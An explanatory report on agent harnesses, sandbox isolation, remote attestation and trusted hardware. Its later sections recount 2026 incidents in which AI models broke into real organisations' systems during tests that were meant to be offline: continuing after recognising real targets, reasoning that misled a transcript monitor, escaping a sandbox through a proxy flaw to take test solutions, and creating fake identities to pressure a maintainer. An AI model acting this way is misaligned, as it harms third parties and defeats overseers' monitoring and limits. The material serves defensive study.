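Checking effects can also miss leaks. Singh and Srinivasa added a filter that blocked any request containing a complete line from a secret file, but two attacks in the larger experiment got past it by sending the secret value without the rest of its line. In a separate study of 72 runs, their automatic check for leaked secrets missed three leaks that later decoding revealed. The experiments were all small, and the main ones used a single model on tasks that Singh and Srinivasa wrote. They show that a sandbox can pass its tests while the whole agent leaks a secret, but not how often that happens in normal use.

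### Testing a harness's own claims

Joshi's *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (November 2026) sets out 30 decisions a harness builder has to make, such as how a session ends or what a sandbox hides. For each one, Joshi lists the options, writes a testable rule, describes cases that break it and proposes a test. Joshi then applied the resulting checklist to Crewroom, the harness on which most of the catalogue is based. Crewroom met 11 items and failed 14, and Joshi did not test the other five.

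In one of the failures, the harness, Crewroom, wrongly reported that it had enforced a time limit. Joshi gave a command three seconds to run. Crewroom reported that it had timed out, but the command kept running, finished its work and held up the session for 45 seconds. In another test, Joshi pressed Ctrl-C during a 30-second command. Crewroom immediately reported that the command had been "aborted before completion", but it ran to the end in all three attempts. Joshi discovered both errors by checking what the commands had done.

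The rule that every factual claim in the prompt be true for the session is one of the 14 failures. Joshi proposes including a sentence about the environment only when the session's settings make it true. This isn't enough for claims about a sandbox. On the bare machine, the settings declare a sandbox that can't start, so a prompt based on them would contain a false statement. The harness should instead base claims about the sandbox on a status report or a probe, and leave out any it can't support.

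The prompt tests that Joshi had planned but not yet run have a similar limit. They would build the prompt for each model family and type of chat, search it for contradictory claims, such as conflicting statements about whether there is a sandbox, and compare the tools it names with those the model can use. They can't find a prompt that consistently describes a sandbox that isn't there.

Joshi also checks whether a test can detect a fault by adding one to a copy of the program and seeing whether the test fails. A harness developer could check probes the same way, by running them with the sandbox turned off. A probe that still passes provides no evidence that the sandbox enforces the restriction.

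The score of 11 out of 30 is weak evidence about harnesses in general. Joshi wrote the checklist, the scoring rule and the harness, and nobody else scored the results or repeated the tests. Most scenarios ran once, with scripted replies in place of a real model, and one counterexample was enough to fail an item. Crewroom is a private application, and Joshi hasn't published the test scripts. The failures are more convincing than the passes, since a developer has little reason to invent faults in their own product.

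The checklist is least informative about the sandbox itself. Joshi reports that the items on permissions and hidden login keys failed, but doesn't describe what went wrong. Five items were left untested, including the one that calls for trying renames, links and sockets from inside the sandbox.

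## What remote attestation and trusted hardware can prove

A harness can probe its own sandbox, but someone who doesn't control the machine has to trust the result. Suppose a hospital lets a contractor's agent analyse patient records on a rented cloud server, and the contractor declares that the agent has no outbound network access. The hospital can't log in to the server to check, so a dishonest contractor, or an intruder who controls the server, could send a false capability report that lists every restriction as enforced.

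With remote attestation, the server's hardware signs a report showing which software started on the server. It signs with a key that the contractor's software can't read. Whether the report also supports the claim of "no outbound network" depends mostly on where the network filter runs.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, set out the general model that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published as RFC 9334. It has three main roles:

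- The attester is the machine whose state is in question. It produces evidence, such as a signed list of the software it loaded.
- The verifier compares the evidence with reference values, which describe known-good software and settings, and issues an attestation result.
- The relying party reads the result and decides what the attester may do.

In the example, the cloud server is the attester and the hospital is the relying party. The hospital can run the verifier itself or use an independent one. The chip's manufacturer vouches that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.

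Software that measured itself could report false values, so the model has one part of the attester measure another. These parts can form a chain. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system's kernel, and the kernel can measure an application such as an agent harness. Nothing measures the read-only code at the start of the chain, so the verifier has to accept the manufacturer's assurance about it.

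By default, the relying party assumes that the attester does not comply. This rule is fail-closed: the relying party grants access only after receiving a valid result that satisfies its policy, so it denies access if the verifier is unreachable, just as it does after a failed check. Birkholz and colleagues also allow the relying party to give an unattested system reduced access.

### Measured launch, the signed report and the nonce

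The hospital's records need a trusted execution environment (TEE), an area that the hardware isolates so that the host can't read or alter its contents. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains how AMD's server chips isolate a whole virtual machine. The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps the key from the hypervisor, the host program that runs virtual machines.

Attestation then works as follows:

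1. A separate processor on the AMD chip computes a hash of the virtual machine's initial image. A hash is a short value that changes if any part of the image changes. This step is the measured launch.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, an unpredictable number that it uses once.
3. The virtual machine requests a report. The separate processor puts the measurement and the nonce in it and signs it with a key derived from secrets in the chip.
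4. The verifier checks the signature against AMD's certificates, the measurement against its reference value, and the nonce against the one it sent.

Intel's equivalent technology, TDX, has a broadly similar mechanism, according to *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026).

The nonce stops the contractor from saving a good report and sending it again after changing the software. It proves that the chip signed the report after the verifier chose the number, but the measurement inside may be much older. Birkholz and colleagues add up the two delays:

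age = (time of result − time nonce sent) + (time of signing − time of measurement).

Suppose the server launched the virtual machine six hours ago, and the verifier gets its answer two seconds after sending the nonce. The signature is at most two seconds old, but the measurement is about six hours old. The calculation depends on the attester reporting its own delay correctly. Even a recent result can be out of date, since the machine's state may change immediately after the chip signs the report.

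### Releasing a secret only after verification

The hospital can encrypt the records and withhold the key until the server passes verification. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes this as the normal use of AMD's reports. The virtual machine's owner checks the report before supplying decryption keys or data. Similarly, in an example from Birkholz and colleagues, a manufacturer releases an AI model to a customer's device only after the device passes verification.

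The agent then can't read the records, whatever the harness does, because the hospital still has the key. By contrast, a harness that fails closed has to detect the gap and stop, and a modified harness could skip that step. The hospital also has to make sure that only the attested virtual machine can receive the key. Usually, the virtual machine includes the hash of its public key in the signed report, and the hospital encrypts the records key with that public key.

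This protects only work that needs the secret. An agent without the records can still run and use the network for other purposes. The hospital also cannot take the key back after releasing it.

Using a separate key for each batch of records limits the loss. With 1,000 records in 20 batches, a server that fails verification before the eighth batch has received only 350 records. But this helps only if the problem appears in the attestation evidence. If an intruder takes over the virtual machine without restarting it, the launch measurement stays the same and the hospital keeps releasing keys.

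### Results between pass and fail

A verifier may be able to confirm some facts about a machine and not others. Voit, Birkholz and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation Results for Secure Interactions*, an IETF draft from May 2026, define eight kinds of claim to cover this. They concern the machine's identity, hardware, configuration, running programs, files, memory protection, storage encryption and sources of data. Each claim falls into one of four tiers:

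| Tier | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affirming | the verifier supports the claim | the configuration is a known and approved one |
| Warning | the verifier has a specific concern | security settings are unavailable to the verifier |
| Contraindicated | the machine is untrustworthy in this respect | the configuration has unacceptable vulnerabilities |
| None | the verifier makes no assertion | the evidence is insufficient |

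If several findings apply to one claim, the verifier must report one from the worst tier. The hospital could release all the records when every claim is affirming, an anonymised sample when there is a warning, and nothing otherwise. The relying party carries out this reduced-reach downgrade, so it doesn't depend on the harness removing its own tools.

The tiers distinguish a known problem from missing information, as the sets A and U did earlier. But the affirming tier for running programs has one code for a machine that has loaded only approved software during and after startup, and another for a machine on which the verifier checked only the software loaded during startup. A hospital that accepts any affirming result would treat these machines the same, though the difference is large for a coding agent, which writes and runs new programs throughout its work.

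None of the eight claims is specifically about blocking outbound network access. A verifier would have to check the network rules as part of the configuration, and the hospital couldn't tell from an affirming code whether it had done so. "Attestation Results for Secure Interactions" leaves it to each verifier to publish what it evaluates, so the hospital needs to know which settings the reference value covers before it can rely on the result for this limit.

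### "No outbound network" in two places

Let K(r) be the code and settings on which a restriction r depends, and V the code and settings that the report measures. The report can support r only if

K(r) ⊆ V.

Suppose the contractor blocks the network with firewall rules inside the attested virtual machine. K(r) then includes the virtual machine's kernel, the firewall program and the rules. If all of them are in the initial image, the measurement covers them. If the contractor deletes the blocking rule before launch, the hash changes and the verifier rejects it.

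The launch measurement covers the rules only if they are in the image. If the virtual machine downloads them after it starts, the measurement is the same whether they block everything or nothing. In that case, the contractor could include a small program in the image that measures the rules before applying them, which would add another step to the chain of measurements.

If the cloud operator blocks network access outside the virtual machine, in the host's software or on a router, the AMD report contains nothing about that block. The report measures only the virtual machine, and Asad and colleagues place the hypervisor, the host's operating system and the network outside the trust boundary. The operator could remove the block without changing the measurements in the report.

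The host's filter has an advantage of its own, however, because the agent can't reach it:

| | Filter inside the attested virtual machine | Filter in the host's network |
|---|---|---|
| Report can cover it | yes, if the rules are measured | no |
| Operator can remove it without failing verification | no | yes |
| Agent with administrator rights in the virtual machine can remove it | yes | no |

The hospital has reason to want both filters, because the inner one protects against a dishonest operator and the outer one protects against an agent that gains administrator rights. If the agent gains those rights on a server whose operator has removed the outer filter, neither helps.

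Even a perfect network filter doesn't keep all data inside the virtual machine. Asad and colleagues note that the hardware protects only data in the virtual machine's memory. If the agent writes patient records to a disk that the operator controls, those records need separate disk encryption.

### Why software identity doesn't settle behaviour

Asad and colleagues describe a measurement as "identity, not behavior". A hash of an image with a hidden back door is as accurate as any other hash, and the verifier rejects the image only if it isn't on the approved list. An approved image can also contain a bug that lets an attacker take control after launch.

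If a contractor built an image of the bare machine, where the sandbox can't start, every copy would still match its reference value. Somebody therefore has to test the image before a verifier approves it. Attestation makes testing more useful because the test's result should apply to every machine with the same measurement, as long as the sandbox doesn't depend on anything outside the image.

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) draws the same distinction for grant evaluation. It proposes that a funding agency run an AI model in a TEE to help assess applications. Attestation could show that the declared model and scoring rules processed the original application, but not that the score was fair.

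An agent makes the problem harder because its behaviour depends on what it reads. A malicious instruction in a patient's file could change what the agent does next without altering the measured software.

Older research proposed two ways to make attestation describe a system's behaviour more directly. In property-based attestation, the verifier receives a statement such as "this system isolates its processes" instead of a hash. A trusted party certifies which configurations have the property, so a harmless software update doesn't necessarily cause a rejection, but that party has to judge each configuration correctly. In semantic attestation, a trusted runtime checks a program against stated rules and reports the outcome. The relying party has to trust the runtime but not every program it runs, and it learns only about properties the runtime can check.

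*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) describes AEGIS, a system for AI agents on supercomputers. AEGIS gives each agent a signed profile that lists the files, network addresses and tools it may use and sets limits on data and running time. A monitor in the operating system records the agent's system calls and sends signed evidence to a central verifier, which can slow, suspend or stop the job.

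AEGIS detected all four kinds of attack that Li and colleagues implemented, with a median delay under one second when the monitor reported every second. In one comparison, the profiles alone detected 75% of attacks, and adding patterns from known attacks raised this to 100%. The developers wrote the attacks used in these tests themselves.

The hospital couldn't adopt AEGIS as it is, because Li and colleagues assume that the defender controls the cluster, including the monitor and the verifier. The hospital would first need evidence that the monitor on the contractor's server was genuine. AEGIS also responds after an action has happened. A connection of 100 megabits per second can carry about 12 megabytes in one second, and a login key is only a few kilobytes, so AEGIS would stop the job too late to keep the key secret.

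### Proof that a guardrail ran

In *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system for users of an agent that somebody else runs. The developer may advertise a guardrail, a check on the agent's inputs, outputs or tool calls, and then skip it. Publishing the whole agent would let users check whether the guardrail runs, but it would also reveal the developer's private prompts.

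One design puts an open-source guardrail in a wrapper program inside a trusted execution environment. The hardware platform measures the wrapper, which then loads the private agent and passes every message through the guardrail. For each response, the platform signs a document containing the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the user's input and the response. The user can check that the measurement matches one computed from the public code and that the hash matches the conversation.

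Jin and colleagues tested this with OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification failed every time, as it should have. The costs were:

| | Without the TEE | With the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Delay in guardrail checks and responses | baseline | 25% to 38% longer |
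| Creating the signed document | not needed | about 0.1 seconds |
| Server cost per hour | $0.0104 | $0.192 |

Over a 730-hour month, the server cost rises from about $8 to $140, roughly 18.5 times as much. Most of the increase comes from the larger server, because the guardrail and its operating system have to fit in memory. The added cost would be smaller for an agent that already needed a large server. The delays varied a lot between requests, so the percentages are only approximate.

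The proof shows that the guardrail ran, not that it decided correctly. In the tests, the content-safety guardrail caught only 54% of unsafe examples. A dishonest developer can also study the public guardrail and find ways around it, so Jin and colleagues warn against advertising the system as proof of safety.

A more serious problem for coding agents is that the TEE doesn't measure the private agent. An agent that can run arbitrary commands inside the TEE may be able to bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts that can't execute anything. A coding agent needs to execute commands, so its developer would have to run them in an inner sandbox where they can't affect the wrapper, and the proof would be only as reliable as that sandbox.

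The hospital would also have to trust Amazon, because Amazon's hypervisor measures the code and protects the signing keys in this design. AMD's design, by contrast, is meant to protect against a malicious hypervisor. Amazon's system can therefore resolve the hospital's doubts about the contractor but not about Amazon itself.

### Hardware evidence for an agent's records

The hospital may also want to know afterwards what the agent did. A harness can keep a signed log, but the software that writes the log is the same software that performed the actions, a problem Sokolov (2026) describes in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*. The signature shows which key signed the log, but not whether the software was the approved version.

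Sokolov's proposal links each record to evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that keeps measurements in registers. Software can add a measurement to a register but can't set the register to a chosen value. Each addition replaces the old value with

new value = H(old value, measurement),

where H is a hash function, so the result depends on every measurement and on their order. The TPM signs the registers together with extra data, which in this case includes a nonce and a hash of the recorded outcome.

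A reviewer then gets two separate answers. The log shows whether somebody authorised the action, and the TPM's evidence shows whether the machine matched its approved state. An action can be authorised and still come from a machine that fails the comparison. Sokolov tried four cases:

| Case | Verdict |
|---|---|
| approved state, new nonce | attested |
| different measurement for the model | contested |
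| old evidence sent in reply to a new nonce | expired |
| different outcome presented with the same evidence | rejected |

The experiment used a software imitation of a TPM, an invented agent record and a simplified verifier, so it shows that the method can work but provides no hardware guarantee. Linking an outcome to the evidence doesn't make it true. If the harness records "network blocked" when the network is open, the TPM protects that false statement from later changes. The reviewer needs a reason to trust the software that wrote the record, which requires measuring that software too.

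Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, repeated the work with Veraison, an open-source verifier, this time storing the outcome's hash in a TPM register. Veraison affirmed the correct evidence and returned a contraindicated status for either a changed outcome or a damaged signature. However, the reference value included the expected outcome, so an agent whose results vary would need a new reference value for each outcome, or another way to link the two.

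Veraison affirmed old evidence, which should also have failed. Its scheme for this type of TPM evidence checked the signature and the registers but never compared the evidence's nonce with the one Veraison had sent. The result still included the new nonce, which made it look as if the two had been compared. Someone who had captured one good piece of evidence could reuse it after the machine changed, as long as the reference value and key stayed the same.

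Sokolov read Veraison's source code and found that its other TPM scheme also failed to compare the nonces. Three schemes for other hardware, including AMD's SEV-SNP, did compare them. Sokolov then added a line that made the nonce in the evidence available to Veraison's policy, and a policy rule that compared it with the expected nonce. With both changes, Veraison affirmed evidence in the session it was produced for and rejected an identical copy in a later session.

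Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026. On 10 July, a Veraison contributor submitted a change that made the nonce available and added tests for reused evidence, and a maintainer approved it. The change didn't include the rule that compares the nonces, so an operator with only that change would still need to add one. Sokolov ran only one of the two affected schemes, and used an imitation TPM. But the missing comparison was in the verifier's code, so it would have affected a real TPM too.

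The verifier affirmed old evidence, which is the same kind of failure as a backend wrongly reporting success. A hospital that released its key after every affirming result would have released it to the machine presenting that evidence. Before relying on a verifier, a relying party should test that it rejects an old report, an altered image and a damaged signature.

### Attacks on trusted hardware

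Some attacks on TEEs expose the data inside them, and others let the attacker forge attestation reports. A forged report is worse for a declared restriction, because the hospital can no longer tell whether the approved software started.

In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device on the connection between a server's processor and its memory. It works with the DDR5 memory in recent servers. SecurityWeek reports that two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only with the older DDR4. TEE.fail can expose secrets on current Intel and AMD systems, and the researchers also used it to break attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. According to The Hacker News (2025), there was no evidence of its use outside research, and software defences would probably be expensive.

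AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it didn't plan to provide a mitigation, because physical attacks fall outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the list of attackers the design is supposed to resist. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In taking this position, neither vendor was disputing that the attack works.

The exclusion matters most when someone with a reason to cheat has physical possession of the machine. Asad and colleagues point out that the company hosting a cloud server usually also runs its hypervisor. With AMD's design, customers don't have to trust that company's software, but they must still trust its staff not to tamper with the hardware. A hospital might accept this for a large data centre with guards and access records, but it has much less reason to do so for a server in the contractor's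 own office.

Vendors sometimes narrow the range of attacks they exclude from their security guarantees. AMD added a startup check after the BadRAM attack, which made two memory addresses refer to the same location. The attestation report shows whether the check finished, so a verifier can reject machines where it didn't.

Side-channel attacks infer secrets from effects such as timing or patterns of memory use. The TDXRay attack, for example, traces the memory access patterns of virtual machines protected by Intel's TDX, and requires only control of the host's software. *TDXRay* reports that AMD described the techniques as known and outside the threat model for its own SEV-SNP, and advised developers to follow existing practices, such as writing code whose timing doesn't depend on secrets. An operator who learns something about the patient records this way hasn't opened a network connection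 for the agent, so the attack weakens a promise to keep data from the operator more than it weakens a network limit.

A software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan chips, the first generation with SEV-SNP, is harder to dismiss. Shen and Qin assumed an attacker who controls the host and can replace its firmware, which matches the usual threat model for these chips. They extracted the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, and could then forge attestation reports for any firmware version.

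AMD had designed those keys so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't compromise newer versions. In simplified form, the seed for version v is

seed(v) = H applied 255 − v times to the root secret.

Hashing a newer firmware version's seed produces the seeds of older versions, but nobody can practically reverse the hash to get a newer seed from an older one. An attacker with the root secret can derive every seed without reversing the hash. Requiring up-to-date firmware doesn't protect a verifier from this attacker, who can forge the version number along with everything else.

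Shen and Qin told AMD about the first part of the attack in January 2026 and the second in April. AMD acknowledged the first vulnerability and issued a security brief. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on Milan, so it doesn't show that later generations have the same weakness. A relying party worried about the host can reject reports from Milan chips.

### Which restrictions attestation can support

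Attestation is most useful for a restriction that approved software enforces inside the measured environment, with settings that the agent can't change. For the hospital, common restrictions compare as follows:

| Declared restriction | Support from attestation |
|---|---|
| No outbound network, with the filter in the virtual machine | good, if the report covers the rules and the agent lacks administrator rights |
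| No outbound network, with the filter in the host's network | none |
| Writes only in the project folder | good, if the report covers the sandbox and its settings |
| No reading of login keys | good on the same condition, and unnecessary for keys that never reach the machine |
| The operator can't read the data | partial, because vendors exclude physical and side-channel attacks |
| The agent stops after one hour | weak where the clock is outside the TEE |
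| An outside tool server keeps no data | none from the agent's own report |
| The agent won't misuse an allowed connection | none |

The "good" entries hold only if somebody has tested the approved image, the verifier checks the nonce, and nobody has broken the hardware. They also describe the machine only at launch, so a later intrusion could remove the restriction without changing the report.

The time limit is weak because the host decides when the virtual machine runs, and Birkholz and colleagues note that many TEEs lack a trustworthy internal clock. The hospital can keep time itself and stop accepting requests after an hour. This ends the agent's access to the hospital but may not stop its process.

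The outside tool server needs its own attestation. According to Birkholz and colleagues, the trustworthiness of a system with several parts depends on evidence from each part. If the agent sends patient records to a tool server that can't provide such evidence, the hospital has evidence about only the first machine that handled them.

Attestation also can't turn an advisory restriction into an enforced one. On the mixed machine, a report could prove that the harness had set the proxy variables as declared, but a program that ignores them could still connect. A verifier that accounts for this should give the network limit a warning, so that the hospital can withhold the records.

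## What happened when declared isolation was missing

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into real organisations' computer systems during security tests that were meant to run without internet access. Irregular, a company that tests new models for AI developers, had built the test environments, and a misconfiguration had left some of them online.

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a target machine to retrieve secret information, called the flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and set no limits on where Claude could look for the flag.

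The machines could reach the internet, but Anthropic and Irregular both believed the network limit was in force. The limit was therefore part of the gap, R − E, but it was in neither A (restrictions known to be absent) nor U (restrictions whose state is unknown). The bounds on the gap don't hold when a restriction is wrongly believed to be in force.

### What Anthropic's reviews found

Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a sandbox. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January. The AI agents used to search for incidents in the first review had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic found them while collecting material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation that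 had agreed to investigate.

| Model | Runs | What led it outside the exercise | What it made of the real systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | it couldn't find the flag, then found a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | its plan required publishing a malicious package on a public software registry | considered that the registry might be real, then decided it was simulated |
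| Internal research model | 1 | its target machine shut down after 24 hours | decided the internet was a replica, but later recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | it had accidentally made its target unreachable | treated them as part of the exercise |

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to security. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

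The January incident shows that isolation had been missing in some runs for about six months before anyone noticed. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't detected the intrusions either.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Spot checks would probably miss something that rare, but Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations before a model's release. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a set of 5,000 independent runs would have a 39% chance of at least one incident.

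Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its four incidents. If there were several, fixing one wouldn't necessarily cut off internet access in the others. Irregular has since said that it fixed every known issue.

### Who made the claim and who ran the network

Anthropic wrote the statement that there was no internet access, but Irregular ran the network. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between them. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the AI companies and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, and that these tests typically had internet access. Irregular considers controlled internet access essential for some realistic tests.

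If that source is right, perhaps nobody asked the backend to block the network. The backend could then have reported that it had enforced everything requested, even though the prompt was false. Somebody needed to test the prompt's claim directly, for example by attempting a connection from the test machine. Anthropic acknowledges that validating every route to the internet beforehand would have helped.

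The gap was more dangerous in one scenario because the fictional target company had the same name as a real one. Irregular usually checks for such matches, but it overlooked the real company's little-known website. A model that searched for its target could therefore find the real company.

### How the models responded to signs of reality

Anthropic studied its first three incidents by resampling, which means editing a transcript at a chosen point and letting the model continue from there many times.

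Claude Opus 4.7 assumed that the real company was part of the exercise because the test network could reach it and the names matched. Had the machine really been offline, anything it could reach would indeed have belonged to the exercise. The false statement may therefore have made the model treat a reachable system as a permitted one. Resampling showed that evidence about permission affected its behaviour much more than evidence about reality:

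| Change to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 engaged the real company's systems |
|---|---|
| none | 69% |
| a record showing that the business had existed for years | 67% |
| a banner stating that access isn't permitted | 23%, nearly all of which only read data |
| an operator's note prohibiting access | 0% |

Claude Mythos 5 reasoned early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be wrong. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the system's clock showed 2026. When Anthropic showed each piece of evidence by itself to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly identified such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.

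With evidence that the target was real added just before it committed to its plan, Mythos 5 acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, as before. It abandoned its original route only when a tool's output included an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of replays.

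Reminders about which systems were in scope worked best when they were recent. In replays from the original run, which lasted almost 1,900 actions, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the latest message, 40% when it was three turns old, and never when there was no reminder. A harness that corrects its prompt during a long session may therefore need to repeat the correction.

The internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens reasoning about whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded that it wasn't. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the model eventually stopped by itself. But when researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It always stopped when they added a statement to its reasoning that the environment was real.

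Anthropic also helped the research model by changing the instructions to let it end an impossible task without penalty. The model then did so in every replay, within four turns of losing its target. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to end its task eight times but could not because Anthropic's harness was misconfigured.

These experiments suggest that a model that has accepted a false statement about its sandbox may not correct itself when contrary evidence arrives. Because they altered runs that were already under way, they don't measure how the models would have behaved if the prompt had been accurate from the start.

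Mythos 5's reasoning also misled a monitor. Anthropic tested whether the AI monitor it uses to review transcripts after a run would have caught the incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, because that reasoning persuaded it that the environment was simulated. It flagged about half when it couldn't read the reasoning, so a monitor provides little independent protection if it accepts an agent's own account of its sandbox.

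### The same gap at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI had also told models in Irregular's tests that they had no internet access. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of them broke into a real website whose name matched the fictional target's.

Google's Gemini models entered three companies' systems in May. They used publicly available login details in two cases and guessed a password in the third. According to Sabin, the models stopped as soon as they identified the companies as real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that they reportedly retrieved no information. Google security executive Heather Adkins said the company hadn't disclosed the incidents earlier because "the model acted appropriately".

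Stopping was better than continuing, but Gemini stopped only after gaining access. The replays of Anthropic's research model also showed that a few cases are weak evidence that a model will stop reliably.

Mann reports in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 changed a company's internal systems. In The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta confirms that one of its models got internet access through a misconfiguration by Irregular. An Irregular spokesperson, quoted in The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* (2026), called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed.

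Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) counted three AI companies affected through Irregular by early August, and Google's disclosure in September brought the total to four. When several harnesses rely on one backend, a single fault can create the same undetected gap in all of them.

### Operational and alignment failures

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Anthropic had told the models that they were offline, so they arguably had good reason to treat real systems as simulated.

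A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified both operational and alignment failures. The operational failure was that the network was open and Anthropic relied heavily on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. The September assessment describes two alignment failures: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claims about what Claude had believed, because it had based them only on what Claude said it believed.

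Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so a harness developer can address the operational failure without changing the model. The alignment failure affects how much damage an undetected gap in isolation can do. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. They were right, so the figures may not predict how they would behave on real systems.

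### Incidents without a false claim of isolation

Two other incidents from the same summer had different causes. In the one that prompted Anthropic's review, a sandbox was in place, but OpenAI's models broke out of it. According to OpenAI (2026), the environment had no direct internet access, and models could install packages only through an internal proxy. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that proxy, reached the internet, and took test solutions from Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets.

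In the other incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had intentionally provided internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* identifies 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent created fake identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

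AISI had authorised the agents to attack only its simulated networks, but hadn't told them what they were allowed to do on the internet. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the permitted scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains their behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in runs with the necessary instructions.

| Case | Intended network limit | State at the start of the run |
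|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests | no internet | absent |
| OpenAI's break-out | no internet except for package installation | in force, with an unknown flaw |
| AISI's test | internet allowed, attacks only on simulated networks | internet open as intended, with nothing technical to stop attacks elsewhere |

### An empty list that left the network open

A declared network limit can also fail because of a mistake in ordinary code. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, the library behind Claude Code's sandbox, has a setting called `allowedDomains` that lists the sites a command can reach. Anthropic documented an empty list as meaning no network access. In versions before 0.0.16, an empty list removed the network restriction altogether:

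| `allowedDomains` | Intended effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|
| not set | network open | network open |
| empty list | no network | network open |
| `example.com` | only that domain | only that domain |

The library started a proxy to filter traffic only if the list of allowed domains contained at least one entry. That was correct, because with no permitted sites a proxy has nothing to let through. But the library used the same check to decide whether to restrict the network at all, so an empty list left the network unrestricted. Anthropic's fix separated the two decisions, so that any network configuration turns on the restriction, and the proxy starts only if the list contains a domain.

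Testing the sandbox with one permitted domain would have missed the error, since that setting worked. Let N(X) be the set of sites a command can reach when the list is X. Removing domains from a list should never give a command more access, so a correct sandbox satisfies

if X ⊆ Y, then N(X) ⊆ N(Y).

Removing entries from the list should never increase access. The faulty version broke this rule because an empty list gave access to the whole internet. A developer can test the rule by running the same connection attempts under progressively shorter lists, ending with an empty one.

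The flaw, CVE-2025-66479, is rated low in severity. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists a score of 2.3 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the standard scoring system, and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists 1.8 under version 4.0.

GitLab scored the flaw on the assumption that an attacker already has high privileges on the machine, and it rated the loss of confidentiality as low. Neither fits an agent sandbox very well. The code that could exploit the flaw is the code the user wanted to confine, and a user who chose "no network" may have wanted to protect secrets on the machine.

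A security researcher who independently reported the flaw also argued that the score understated the risk. The researcher had shown that connections from Claude Code succeeded despite an empty list. Anthropic fixed the library on 24 November 2025, three days after this report. It fixed Claude Code two days later, but the release note mentioned only a fix to proxy DNS resolution. Anthropic issued the CVE for the library alone. When the researcher asked for a separate CVE for Claude Code, Anthropic replied that the root cause was in the library.

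The researcher's main objection was that Claude Code users had no clear way to learn that they had been exposed. The objection is strong because an update protects only future sessions. Someone who had run untrusted code with an empty list needed to know about the flaw to check old network logs and replace login keys.

### What each response would have changed

None of the three responses would have made any difference to what happened in Irregular's tests or in sandbox-runtime, because the harness and its operators didn't know about the gap. If a check had found the gap before the run, the results could have been:

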